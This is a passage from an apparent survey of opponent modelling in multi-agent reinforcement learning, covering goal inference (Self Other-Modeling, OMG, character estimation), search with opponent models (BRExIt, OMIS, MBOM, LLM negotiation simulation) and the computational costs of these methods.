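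### Self Other-Modeling

An agent that has learned to pursue several goals can use its own policy to model how another agent with any of those goals might behave. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers another's goal by searching for the goal that would have led its own policy to produce the other agent's actions.

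The ego agent has one network with weights θ. Its inputs are the situation, the acting agent's own goal and the other agent's goal, and its outputs are action probabilities and a value estimate. The agents take turns, and inference works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the ego agent forms a guess z̃ that gives every possible goal equal weight.
2. After the other agent moves, the ego agent runs its own network from the other's position. It enters z̃ as the acting agent's goal and its own true goal, z_self, as the other agent's goal.
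3. It computes the loss −log π(a_other | s_other, z̃, z_self; θ), where a_other is the move it has just seen. It then adjusts z̃ by gradient descent to reduce this loss, leaving θ unchanged. Most of the experiments used ten such adjustments per move.
4. It takes the goal with the most weight in z̃ and enters it as the other agent's goal when choosing its own action.

Suppose the other agent moves left, and the network gives that move a probability of 70% if the goal is orange coins, 20% if it is cyan and 10% if it is red. The losses are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. Orange has the lowest loss, so the adjustments shift z̃ towards orange. A choice between separate goals has no gradient, so the method uses a smooth random approximation called a Gumbel-softmax sample.

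After each episode, the A3C algorithm updates θ using the ego agent's rewards. The opponent model has no parameters of its own and changes along with the policy. But the agent has to run gradient descent during play, and Raileanu and colleagues report that it takes longer to train than their baselines.

Step 2 also assumes that the other agent already knows the ego agent's goal. This is usually false early in an episode, because the other agent is still guessing too.

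### Tests in cooperative and competitive games

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three grid games where each agent could see everything except the other's goal. They compared it with an agent that had no opponent model, two agents that learned to predict the other's actions, and an agent that received the other's true goal. One of the action predictors was a version of DRON without its hand-designed inputs.

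In the coin game, two agents share an 8×8 grid with four coins in each of three colours, and each agent has a goal colour. To calculate their shared reward, the number of coins they collect in each colour is squared, then the squares for the two goal colours are added and the square for the third colour is subtracted. If the agents have different goal colours, collecting all eight coins in those colours and no others earns 32, while collecting all twelve coins earns 16.

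Self Other-Modeling earned more reward than all three baselines, though less than the agent that knew the true goal. The baselines picked up as many coins of the useless colour as of their partner's colour. The action predictors were right about half the time, but their policies had not learned to use the predictions to tell the two colours apart.

In the competitive recipe game, each agent has to collect the three items for its own recipe, but there are only enough items for one of them to succeed. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against each baseline and lost 15–20%. The agent that knew its opponent's true goal beat Self Other-Modeling by a wide margin, so faster or more accurate inference could still have helped.

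The door game requires the agents to take different roles. One must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. The switch-holder needs to infer which of five doors its partner wants, but the partner needs to know only its own goal. Self Other-Modeling did better than the baselines on average, but by a smaller margin than in the other games. An agent has to learn both roles before it can use its own policy to model a partner in either one, and inference also took longer in this game.

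Across the three games, the agent identified the other agent's goal in about 60–80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the game. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct inferences came within the first five steps. Making five adjustments per move instead of one improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, but going from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%.

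### When the other agent is not similar

All the agents in these tests learned the same game with the same rewards, so they were likely to behave alike. The method could fail with a partner that pursues a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way.

Suppose the ego agent's goal colour is red, and it has learned to walk to the nearest coin of its goal colour. Its partner's goal colour is orange, but the partner collects distant orange coins first. An orange coin is one step to the partner's left, a cyan coin is three steps to its right and another orange coin is five steps to its right. The partner moves right twice.

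If the ego agent's network gives each of those moves a probability of 10% under an orange goal and 90% under a cyan one, the first move favours cyan by 9 to 1 and the two together favour it by 81 to 1. The second observation therefore makes the ego agent more confident in the wrong goal. The agent then helps to collect cyan coins, each of which reduces the shared reward.

The method also assumes a shared list of goals. If the partner's goal isn't on the list, the ego agent will still infer one of the listed goals. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners that differ from the ego agent, and partners it has not met before, to future work.

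### Inferring what another agent values

Some agents differ in how they weigh several aims rather than in which single aim they pursue. One driver may care mostly about speed and another about safety. Lee and Kwon (2024), in *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call these weights an agent's character. In their driving simulation, a vehicle's reward is

R = c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + c₃R₃ + r_fail

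where R₁ rewards driving close to a target speed, R₂ penalises changing lanes too close to the vehicle behind, and R₃ penalises pointless lane changes. The last term penalises impossible moves. The character is c = (c₁, c₂, c₃).

They first train one policy, π(a | o; c), on many randomly drawn characters. To infer another vehicle's character, the ego agent collects T of its observations oₜ and actions aₜ and finds

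ĉ = argmax_c Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ; c)

This is maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the character c that makes the observed actions most probable. The probabilities of the traffic's movements and of the vehicle's observations can be left out of the formula because they don't depend directly on c. As in Self Other-Modeling, gradient steps adjust one of the network's inputs while its parameters stay fixed. But here the estimated character can be any combination of weights instead of one goal from a list, and the estimate uses the whole recorded trajectory.

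In a simple case, the estimate has an exact formula. Suppose a driver's acceleration is normally distributed around c·x, where x is the gap to its target speed. If gaps of 1 and 2 led to accelerations of 0.5 and 1.2, the most likely c is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.2) / (1² + 2²) = 0.58. A neural policy has no such formula, so Lee and Kwon use gradient ascent. With 1,000 recorded steps, the estimates came close to the true characters after about 500 iterations.

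The method needs the other vehicle's own observations, which the ego agent may have to estimate. Lee and Kwon added random noise to these observations, whose values ranged from −1 to 1. Accuracy was 98.3% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 91.8% at 0.1 and 69.5% at 0.3. Driving rewards stayed high until accuracy fell below about 90%.

Some characters are also hard to tell apart because they lead to similar behaviour. Estimates of c₂ became inaccurate above 1.2, possibly because a driver that already keeps a safe distance hardly changes its behaviour when it gives safety more weight.

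The ego agent uses the inferred characters to predict the other vehicles' actions before it moves. Lee and Kwon compared this agent with one that made the same kind of prediction but assumed that every other vehicle shared its own character. The 21 vehicles were divided into one to five groups, each with a different character.

| Character groups | Average reward with inferred characters | Average reward when assuming similarity |
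|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,899 | 2,899 |
| 2 | 3,047 | 2,784 |
| 3 | 2,976 | 2,646 |
| 4 | 2,948 | 2,566 |
| 5 | 3,051 | 2,629 |

Wrongly assuming similarity reduced the average reward by 14% when there were five groups, and it was worse than making no predictions whenever there were two or more. The size of the effect is puzzling because the rewards are averaged over all the vehicles, while Lee and Kwon state that only one agent used the prediction mechanism.

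The experiment shows that a confident but wrong model of other agents can be worse than no model. It isn't a direct test of Self Other-Modeling, because that method infers the other agent's goal and assumes only that the other agent would pursue it the same way the modelling agent would.

### OMG: subgoals as future states

Both methods need a description of the possible goals in advance, as a list or a set of reward terms. OMG, the 2024 method by Yu and colleagues, instead takes its goals from states that occur during play. Each subgoal is an embedding of a state the game will reach within the next H steps. Different opponents may pass through the same states, so Yu and colleagues expected subgoals to help an agent deal with opponents it had not met.

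Before the main training, a network learns to compress states into embeddings. During play, an inference network takes the history as input and outputs ĝ, an estimate of the other agent's subgoal. The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q(s, ĝ, a).

The inference network is trained on examples of correct subgoals. OMG takes them from recorded play, choosing for each step one of the H states that followed it. To choose, it computes V(sₜ, g), the average Q-value over the ego agent's actions, for each candidate g. The optimistic version, for cooperative games, chooses the state with the highest value, while the conservative version, for games with conflicting interests, chooses the one with the lowest.

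If the next three states have values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the optimistic version chooses the second as the subgoal and the conservative version chooses the first. The inference network then learns to produce an embedding close to that of the chosen state. Its predictions are poor early in training, so the Q-function often receives the chosen subgoal instead, and the inferred subgoal gradually replaces it.

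An OMG subgoal is a predicted future state that matters to the ego agent, and not necessarily one the opponent wants. The ego agent's value estimates determine which state is chosen as the subgoal, and its own actions helped to bring that state about. Predicting this state may be more useful for choosing actions than inferring the opponent's actual intention.

Yu and colleagues tested OMG in three environments, training against ten fixed opponent policies in each:

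- In foraging, OMG scored about the same as the methods that predict actions, including LIAM, but finished in fewer steps. The conservative version did better.
- In predator-prey, OMG played one of three predators and clearly outscored the action predictors. The optimistic version was slightly ahead.
- In StarCraft battles with unfamiliar teammates, the optimistic version won more often than every baseline, while the conservative version did no better than independent Q-learning.

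In one battle with eight soldiers, the optimistic version won 90.2% of games when its seven teammates had trained together and 70.5% when they came from different training runs. An agent from QMIX, a method that trains a whole team together, won 61.0% and 21.6% in the same two conditions. The comparison with LIAM is fairer, because the QMIX agent had not trained with varied teammates.

In foraging, OMG did better when it chose a future state by value than when it always used the state three steps later, the next state or a random one. Its advantage therefore did not come simply from looking further ahead. A ten-step window worked less well than a shorter one, and with a five-step window OMG still chose the very next state 35.4% of the time.

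The accuracy of the inferred subgoals is hard to judge. Yu and colleagues counted the distinct predicted states that the game later reached and divided that count by the length of the trajectory. This ratio rose during training but stayed below about one in six. A low ratio could mean either poor predictions or steady, correct ones, because repeated predictions count only once. An agent that correctly predicted the same final state throughout a ten-state episode would score 0.1.

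OMG also did worse than other methods in some games in the 2026 comparison described in the previous section. Another approach, covered in a later section, defines the goal as a place and predicts a heatmap of likely destinations.

### Acting to reveal a goal

An agent can also influence what it observes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that steers a person towards "critical decision points", situations where people with different goals would act differently. The robot plans with learned predictors rather than using reinforcement learning.

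The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each goal g, a set of policies a person might follow. Averaging those policies gives π̄_g(a | s, H), the probability of action a in state s after history H. When the person acts, the robot updates its belief b(g) by Bayes' rule:

b_new(g) ∝ π̄_g(a | s, H) · b(g)

If a person would fetch a tomato with probability 90% whether they were making salad or stew, seeing them fetch one doesn't help the robot infer which dish they are making. If they would put kale in the bowl with probability 90% when making salad and 10% when making stew, seeing them do so once raises the robot's belief in salad from 50% to 90%. The robot measures how informative a situation is by adding up the differences between the action probabilities for every pair of goals.

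At each turn, the robot simulates several of its own and the person's future moves. It scores the resulting situations for task progress and information about the person's goal, takes the first move towards the best one, and plans again after the person responds. In cooking, it prefers actions that suit many recipes. If the person might be making oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which leaves the person to fetch either salt or sugar.

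Ghose and colleagues tested goal inference in simulation with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average. The robot typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points, using the full history | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Steering towards decision points, ignoring history | 9.46 |
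| Bayesian Delegation, which infers goals without steering the person | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain often committed to specific actions that turned out to be useless for the person's recipe. The steering robot also did worse when it used only one part of its score. When it considered only how many recipes an action suited, it guessed goals well but wasted steps. With only the information term, it wasted fewer steps but guessed goals poorly.

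In hide-and-seek, a seeker robot briefly showed itself to make the hider flee towards a decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In all four simulated environments, it caught hiders faster than a seeker that simply approached the hider and one that explored at random. With physical robots, it needed about 27 time steps, compared with about 51 for the approaching seeker and 66 for the random one.

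### When information is worth its cost

Deliberately seeking information about a partner's goal is worthwhile only if the ego agent loses less reward by doing so than by waiting for the goal to become clear. Suppose the agent earns one point for every step on which it helps its partner with the right goal. Its best guess is right with probability p, and ordinary play will reveal the goal after m steps. If it acts on its guess until then, it loses (1 − p)m points on average. If a probe would reveal the goal at once but lose the agent k points, it is worthwhile only if k < (1 − p)m.

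With m = 10 and p = 0.5, waiting loses 5 points, so a probe that loses only 2 is the better choice. If p is 0.9, waiting loses only 1 point, and the same probe is worse than waiting. The cooking robot gave up almost nothing to get information, because fetching a spoon was useful for several recipes. Betraying a grim opponent is at the other extreme, since it permanently ends cooperation.

An agent needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to make this trade-off. MeLIBA gives its policy this estimate, but Self Other-Modeling passes on only the most likely goal, so its policy receives the same goal whether the probability is 40% or 99%.

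Ghose and colleagues' results also depend on people behaving predictably. The people in their experiments were either simulated or played by one of the researchers, and they kept the same goal throughout. After escaping, the hider always resumed its original route, even though the seeker might be watching. A hider that understood the seeker's method could take a misleading turn at the decision point and make the seeker more confident in the wrong goal.

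## Simulating other agents before acting

Most of the agents described so far feed what they infer into a network that chooses an action directly. An agent that can simulate its environment can also use an opponent model to look ahead. For a candidate action, it predicts how the other agents would respond and what would happen next.

Inferring a model of another agent and searching with that model are separate problems. The model can be a next-action predictor trained on observed play or an inferred goal, and either can be given to a policy as input or used to simulate the other agent. In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, Huang, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that updates its beliefs about other agents' goals within and across episodes and uses those beliefs to guide a planner.

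### Search at decision time

Decision-time search runs before every real move. For each action the agent is considering, it does the following:

1. It takes the action in a simulation and samples the others' actions from the opponent model.
2. It computes the reward and the next state.
3. It continues for L more steps, choosing its own actions with its ordinary policy and the others' with the model.
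4. It adds a learned estimate V of the reward still to come after the last simulated state.

This sequence is called a rollout. After M rollouts, the estimated value of the action is

Q̂(s, a₁) = (1/M) Σₘ [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴸr_L + γᴸ⁺¹V ]

where r₀ to r_L are the simulated rewards. The agent plays the action with the highest estimate, sees what the others really do, and starts a new search.

Suppose the ego agent runs M rollouts for each of A candidate actions, with N other agents present. Each rollout has L + 1 steps and needs N predictions per step, L choices by the ego agent's own policy (its initial action is given) and one value estimate. The total is A × M × (L + 1) × (N + 1) evaluations. With five actions, three rollouts per action, L = 3 and three other agents, that is 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 240, whereas acting directly from the policy takes one. The rollouts can run in parallel, but the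 steps within each must run in order.

Searching without an opponent model can take far more computation. In *Know your Enemy*, Weil, Meuser and colleagues (2023) studied four-player Pommerman, in which each player has six actions and a bomb explodes about ten steps after a player places it. Exploring every combination of moves for ten steps would mean evaluating about 10³¹ states. If a model supplies one move per step for each of the other three players, only the ego agent's 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) action sequences remain. Monte Carlo tree search then concentrates on the most promising of these.

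The speed of the opponent model matters too, because Pommerman allows only 100 milliseconds per move. With 1,000 simulations per move, a search using a hand-written opponent model took 35 milliseconds and won 78% of games. The same search with a neural opponent model took 267 milliseconds and won 76%. Much of the extra time came from running the neural model on one state at a time instead of in batches. The comparison also favoured the hand-written model, because the real opponents ran that same program.

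### BRExIt: opponent models inside tree search

Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, use search to train an agent rather than to choose its moves afterwards. They build on Expert Iteration (ExIt), in which a tree search picks the moves during training and a network, the apprentice, learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search. At each position, the search explores the action with the highest

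Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the action's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and C is a constant. P is the prior, the probability given to the action before any simulation. ExIt takes every prior from the apprentice, so its search starts by assuming that the opponent plays like the apprentice. BRExIt takes the priors for the opponent's turns from an opponent model.

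A prior makes the search explore the opponent's likely moves more often, but the results of the simulations can outweigh it. If the model gives two moves probabilities of 90% and 10% and their results look equally good, the search splits 50 visits into about 46 and 4. If the unlikely move is much better for the opponent, its Q-value rises and the search shifts towards it. With unlimited simulations, the search would eventually choose moves suited to a perfect opponent. Hernandez and colleagues used only 50 simulations per move, so the priors had a strong influence.

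BRExIt's apprentice also predicts the opponent's moves as an auxiliary task, with an architecture based on DPIQN. To separate the two uses of the model, the researchers trained several versions at Connect Four against three fixed opponents: two copies of one agent from different stages of its training, and a player that picked one of these at random for each game. They trained each version ten times against each opponent, for 48 hours per run. The last column below gives the probability that a run of each version ended with a higher win rate than a run of plain ExIt.

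| Version | Auxiliary task | Opponent model in the search | Better than ExIt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRExIt | Yes | The opponent's true policy | Over 97% |
| BRExIt-OMS | Yes | Learned | About 90% |
| ExIt-OMFS | Yes | None | About 20% |

Even a learned model helped when used in the search, but the auxiliary task alone hurt performance. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, by contrast, found that prediction as an auxiliary task improved their agents. Hernandez and colleagues also tried training the opponent model on the opponent's exact action probabilities instead of its observed moves. This made the predictions more accurate but did not significantly improve the win rates of the versions that used the model in search. They discarded the best and worst runs, leaving six per group, so they could have detected only a large difference.

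These win rates are for the apprentice playing without any search. BRExIt therefore does its heavy computation during training, and the trained agent needs only one network evaluation per move. However, each agent faced only the opponent it had trained against, so the experiment does not show how well it would play against others.

### OMIS: predicting from context, then searching

*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OMIS, a method built for opponents that change. The researchers trained a best response to each of ten opponent policies and recorded games between each policy and its best response. They then trained a transformer on these records to predict the best response's action, the opponent's action and the future reward.

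The transformer's input includes 15 examples of the opponent's behaviour from recent episodes, along with the latest steps of the current episode. When the opponent changes, the examples change and so do the outputs, although the network's weights stay fixed. This process, called in-context learning, avoids retraining the network on a handful of games, which Jing and colleagues consider unstable.

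During play, OMIS runs three four-step rollouts for each legal action. In predator-prey, the prey has five actions and three opponents, so this requires the 240 evaluations calculated above. The transformer can produce all its outputs for a state in one pass, so the 60 simulated states need only about 60 passes.

The tests used predator-prey, foraging and Overcooked, with an opponent that switched every 20 episodes to a randomly drawn policy, sometimes one that was new to the agent. OMIS earned a higher average return than every alternative, including DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA, and its results varied less. All the methods used the same type of transformer, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference.

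Jing and colleagues also ran OMIS without the search. It still beat DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA in most cases, but adding the search clearly improved its returns in all three games. They then combined the same policy with the single-player tree search of Weil and colleagues, using a fixed, scripted opponent model. This helped less, and in Overcooked and parts of predator-prey it made the policy worse, probably because the scripted model could not adapt to the current opponent, though the two searches also explore differently.

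The main version of OMIS uses the environment's true transition function. A version that learned this function from data lost some of the advantage but still did better than OMIS without search. Jing and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the search cannot make the policy worse. The proof assumes that the opponent plays the training policy OMIS attributes to it, so it gives no guarantee against an opponent that behaves differently. Jing and colleagues have not tested OMIS against opponents that learn during play, which they expect to be harder.

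### When the opponent is modelling the ego agent

An opponent may itself be modelling the ego agent, which leads to the endless nesting of beliefs mentioned in the first section. Albrecht and Stone use the term recursive reasoning for methods that simulate this nesting to a fixed depth.

In one common scheme, a level-0 agent does not model other agents, and a level-k agent plays a best response to a level-(k − 1) agent. If a level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors favours rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock. Deeper reasoning is not always better, because a level-2 agent beats a level-1 opponent but a level-3 agent loses to it.

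*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (2019) describes the result as a hierarchy of nested single-agent planning problems. Solving them by search quickly becomes impractical. With one opponent, five actions, three rollouts and four steps, a search needs 60 predictions of the opponent's moves. If the opponent is also assumed to search, each of those predictions requires 60 predictions of the ego agent's moves, or 3,600 in total. A third level raises this to 216,000. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore limits k according to the agent's computing resources.

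Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) avoid this multiplication in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* by storing each level as a network. Their method, MBOM, trains a level-0 network on the opponent's observed actions. It then simulates the ego agent responding to that network and tries random sequences of opponent actions to find which opening action would earn the opponent the most. Fine-tuning the level-0 network on these actions produces a level-1 network, and repeating the process produces a level-2 network. Each extra level adds one round of simulation and fine-tuning instead of multiplying the work by 60.

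The opponent's depth of reasoning is unknown, so MBOM weights each network's predictions by the probability that the opponent reasons at that network's level. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, much as the cooking robot did for a person's possible goals, and smooths them over time before using them as weights.

In one test, the ego agent was a goalkeeper facing different shooters. The table shows its win rate with MBOM, plain PPO and Meta-MAPG, which learns to anticipate how opponents will update their policies.

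| Shooter | PPO | Meta-MAPG | MBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40.6% | 44.4% | 59.5% |
| Learning | 21.5% | 36.6% | 51.3% |
| Learning and predicting the goalkeeper | 25.8% | 31.1% | 64.2% |

With only the level-0 network, MBOM did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the other two kinds. Nested reasoning therefore seems useful mainly when the opponent adapts. Adding levels doesn't always help, because each network learns from simulations based on the one below and can inherit its errors. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on MBOM's total error that grows with the number of levels.

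### Language models that rehearse a negotiation

Language models can imitate an opponent from a record of its behaviour, without training on that opponent. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) does this with nested reasoning, using a separate session with the model to predict each opponent's next move. In a game where players try to guess 80% of the group's average number, its predictions were more accurate than a prompting baseline's from the first round.

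*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* simulates entire negotiations. In one of its two games, a buyer who can pay up to 63 negotiates with a seller whose item costs 43 to produce. Neither knows the other's limit, and they play repeatedly, with up to ten turns per negotiation.

On each of its turns, the agent brainstorms several strategies and writes a candidate message for each. A second language model reads all the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and then answers in the opponent's place. When the reply is uncertain, this model has instructions to assume the one that is best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try new approaches. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for every candidate and sends the message with the highest simulated reward.

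The number of candidates determines how much computation this takes. The table compares the results of agents running on Gemini with those of the same model answering directly.

| Candidates | Tokens used, relative to answering directly | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
| 4 | 11 times | 12.1 ± 5.9 |
| 6 | 22 times | 12.9 ± 3.5 |
| 8 | 26 times | 11.6 ± 3.1 |
| 10 | 29 times | 12.7 ± 5.4 |

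Going from two candidates to four brought most of the benefit, and the differences beyond four are well within the margins of error. Llama gained more from extra candidates, rising from 8.8 with four to 13.3 with six. The simulations can run in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the number of tokens.

With five candidates, the method had a larger gain than several alternatives in 11 of 12 cases, which covered three other language models, both games, and both roles or turn orders. The simulation did not always account for this advantage. When Qwen played the buyer, simulating the opponent produced a gain of 10.0, compared with 4.1 when a model rated the candidates without simulation. When Qwen played the seller, the gains were 18.5 and 18.1. The variety of candidates also mattered. Qwen's gain as buyer fell from 10.0 to 1.6 when the candidates were independently sampled messages instead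 of brainstormed strategies, even though it still simulated the opponent.

Using a separate opponent model generally worked better than having one model simulate all the negotiations in a single long answer. The separate model also became better at identifying the best candidate with more observations of the real opponent's behaviour.

The plain language model generates the agent's own future moves in these simulations. Another round of brainstorming and simulation could generate them instead, but the computation would grow exponentially with each layer, so most of the experiments used only one layer.

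### How small errors compound

A rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so one wrong prediction can lead to a situation that the real game never reaches. OMIS correctly predicted 56.3% of unfamiliar partners' actions in a foraging game. If its errors were independent, it would get four actions in a row right only 10% of the time. With familiar partners in Overcooked, its accuracy was 79.8%, which on the same assumption would give four correct predictions in a row 41% of the time.

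The search still improved OMIS's play. As in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, prediction errors matter only if they change which action looks best.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* proves a limit on how much errors in the opponent model can distort a plan's simulated value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the opponent's choice at turn h differ from the true ones by at most εₕ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of choices. The simulated value is then wrong by at most the sum of εₕ over the opponent's remaining turns. With five turns left and an error of 0.05 at each, the value can be off by 0.25. An agent choosing between two plans could lose up to 0.5, if the worse plan looks 0.25 too good and the better one 0.25 too bad. The bound grows only in proportion to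 the number of turns, but it assumes that the model is this accurate in every situation, including ones the opponent has never been in. A learned model of the environment adds its own errors, which Yu and colleagues note also compound as MBOM's rollouts get longer.

Short rollouts limit the effect of errors in the opponent model. OMIS stops after four steps and uses a value estimate for the rest. Its search discount of 0.7 gives that estimate a weight of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Averaging several rollouts reduces random variation but does not correct a model that is consistently wrong.

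OMIS also reverts to its original policy when the best action's estimated return is too close to zero, on the assumption that a large return indicates confidence. Removing this rule lowered returns in foraging and Overcooked. This result is puzzling because the threshold listed for both games is 0, and a neural network's estimate would almost never be exactly 0.

Another safeguard is to let the simulated opponent depart from the model. BRExIt does this through its priors, and Weil and colleagues tried a version of their search in which the nearest opponent could make any move. Against opponents that matched the hand-written model, this version raised the win rate from 78% to 91%. But in the official version of Pommerman, whose built-in players behave somewhat differently, it won only 66% of games, while the simpler search still won 78%. Most of the difference was due to extra draws. Weil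 and colleagues suspect that the simulated opponents played better than the built-in players could, which made the agent too cautious to beat them.

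## What opponent modelling costs

Opponent modelling has costs even without the search described in the previous section, which can take hundreds of network evaluations per move:

- computation per step, the extra work an agent does before each action
- training time, the extra hours before the agent is ready to play
- tuning, the trial runs a researcher needs to choose a method's settings
- access to other agents' observations and actions
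- data, the experience an agent needs to learn a model and keep it up to date
- error, the reward an agent loses by acting on a wrong model

A method can be cheap in one of these respects and expensive in another.

### Computation and training time

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues timed five agents in their predator-prey game, which has three opponents and 100 steps per episode. All five agents learned their policies with PPO for 20 million steps, and each run used four cores of the same type of server processor. The figures in brackets are ratios to PPO without opponent modelling.

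| Method | Operations per step | Time per step | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent modelling | 49.3 million | 1.83 ms | 3.18 hours |
| LIAM | 53.4 million (1.08) | 2.73 ms (1.49) | 3.43 hours (1.08) |
| MIX | 61.0 million (1.24) | 5.18 ms (2.83) | 4.32 hours (1.36) |
| OMG | 57.9 million (1.17) | 2.94 ms (1.61) | 8.49 hours (2.67) |
| MeLIBA | 51.8 million (1.05) | 3.36 ms (1.84) | 25.58 hours (8.04) |

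LIAM added only 15 minutes to training. MIX, which runs four encoders, needed only 24% more operations than plain PPO but took almost three times as long per step, probably because running several small networks adds overhead not included in the operation count. At 5.18 milliseconds per step, MIX can still make about 190 decisions per second.

MIX's training time rose by much less than its time per step. At the plain agent's 1.83 milliseconds per step, running 20 million steps one after another would take more than ten hours, so even that agent's training must have processed many steps at once. Time per step therefore matters mainly when the agent plays.

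OMG and MeLIBA took much longer to train, for different reasons. OMG's 8.49 hours include first training the network that compresses game states. The researchers reused that network in every run against the same set of opponents, so the average training time per run falls when there are several runs. The computation in MeLIBA's training update grows with the square of the episode length, because its decoder predicts all of the opponents' remaining actions from the embedding at each step. A 100-step episode therefore involves 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 predictions per opponent instead of 100, and a 200-step episode would involve about four times as many. The decoder does not run during play, so MeLIBA can add the fewest operations per step of play and still take the longest to train.

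These ratios come from one small game whose observations are short lists of numbers. If the agent had to process images or the simulator were slow, opponent modelling would probably account for a smaller share of the total. A graphics processor (GPU) could also change the ranking. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so the table doesn't show which one would reach a given score first. Training times from one project are a poor guide to another. Petran and Edelkamp needed about seven hours on one GPU to train a pair of agents, one with an opponent model and one without, for at most 1.5 million steps each.

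### Tuning

MIX has four settings of its own, such as how far ahead to predict rewards, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues considered three to five values for each. Trying every combination would take 135 runs per game. A full search is probably unnecessary because the settings they varied in predator-prey made little difference to performance.

The whole project used about 40,000 CPU-hours, a quarter of them for exploration and tuning. That quarter is equivalent to almost 600 MIX runs in predator-prey, at about 17 CPU-hours each. The project compared several methods across four games, so producing a single working agent would take far less compute.

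The researchers tuned PPO on the agent without opponent modelling and then used those settings for every method. This reduced the number of runs needed and prevented any method from benefiting from a better-tuned policy learner. They acknowledge that tuning PPO for each method could change the gaps between methods. Unstable training can also waste time. In football, two of MeLIBA's 20 runs broke down in the last tenth of training.

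### How the cost grows with the number of agents

One ego agent with a separate model of every other agent needs N − 1 models. If all N agents do the same, as in the version of MADDPG with learned copies, they need N(N − 1) models in total. The number of joint actions grows much faster:

| Agents | Separate models | Joint actions, with five actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 12 | 625 |
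| 10 | 90 | about 9.8 million |
| 100 | 9,900 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ |

A network that predicts each agent's action separately avoids the exponential growth, since it needs only five outputs per agent. But separate predictions don't capture coordination between the agents. Suppose two opponents always move together, going left half the time and right half the time. Separate predictions give each opponent a 50% chance of going left, which implies a 25% chance for each of the four combinations, including the two that never happen.

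Larger groups also need more experience. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a single agent needs at least ten thousand samples to learn the video game Pong, and that the need for data grows when several agents learn at once. Lowe and colleagues give the example of N agents that each choose between two actions at random and earn a reward only when they all agree. They argue that the chance of one episode pushing the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ. With three agents, one episode in eight is useful, and with ten agents only one in 1,024. The argument works only if agreeing on one particular action earns the reward. If agreeing on either action does, the two cancel out and there is no right direction at the start.

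Designers can reduce the number of models, but each shortcut discards information:

- **Shared weights.** In MADDPG, every copy of a given agent's policy learns from the same kind of record, so the other agents could share one copy. This reduces N(N − 1) models to N. A single network can represent everyone if all the agents behave alike. If they differ, it predicts their average behaviour unless it also receives something that distinguishes them, such as a label or their recent actions.
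- **One joint model.** MIX summarises all the opponents in one embedding, which has 20 numbers for three predators and 32 for six football players. The policy's input stays small, but the embedding has less room for each opponent and may not record which of them did what.
- **Neighbours only.** Lowe and colleagues suggest a critic that considers only nearby agents. If opponent models had the same restriction, 100 agents with four neighbours each would need 400 models instead of 9,900. They would have no prediction for an agent approaching from further away.
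- **Averaging over neighbours.** The ego agent can receive just the average of its neighbours' actions, which takes up the same space for four neighbours or forty. If half of them turn left and half turn right, the average is the same whichever ones turn left, even if one of them is about to block the ego agent's path.

### Access to other agents' data

The methods covered so far differ in what they need to know about other agents:

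| Method | Needed during training | Needed during play |
|---|---|---|
| FAM | Only the ego agent's own data | Only the ego agent's own data |
| LIAM, MIX | Others' observations and actions | Only the ego agent's own data |
| MADDPG with learned copies | Others' observations and actions | Only the ego agent's own data |
| DPIQN | Others' actions | Only the ego agent's own data |
| MeLIBA | Full state and others' actions | Full state and others' actions |

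When one team runs every agent in a simulator, it can collect data on the opponents with almost no extra effort. To prepare for a real competitor, the designer has to train the ego agent against substitutes, and the agent may get less reward if the competitor behaves differently from them.

Some methods need other kinds of hidden information. Petran and Edelkamp use the opponent's rewards and the true state of the game to label their training examples. They also have to train their opponent model on recorded games before reinforcement learning starts. Otherwise, its early predictions are mostly noise, so the Q-network learns to ignore them and rarely starts using them later.

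### How much data a model needs

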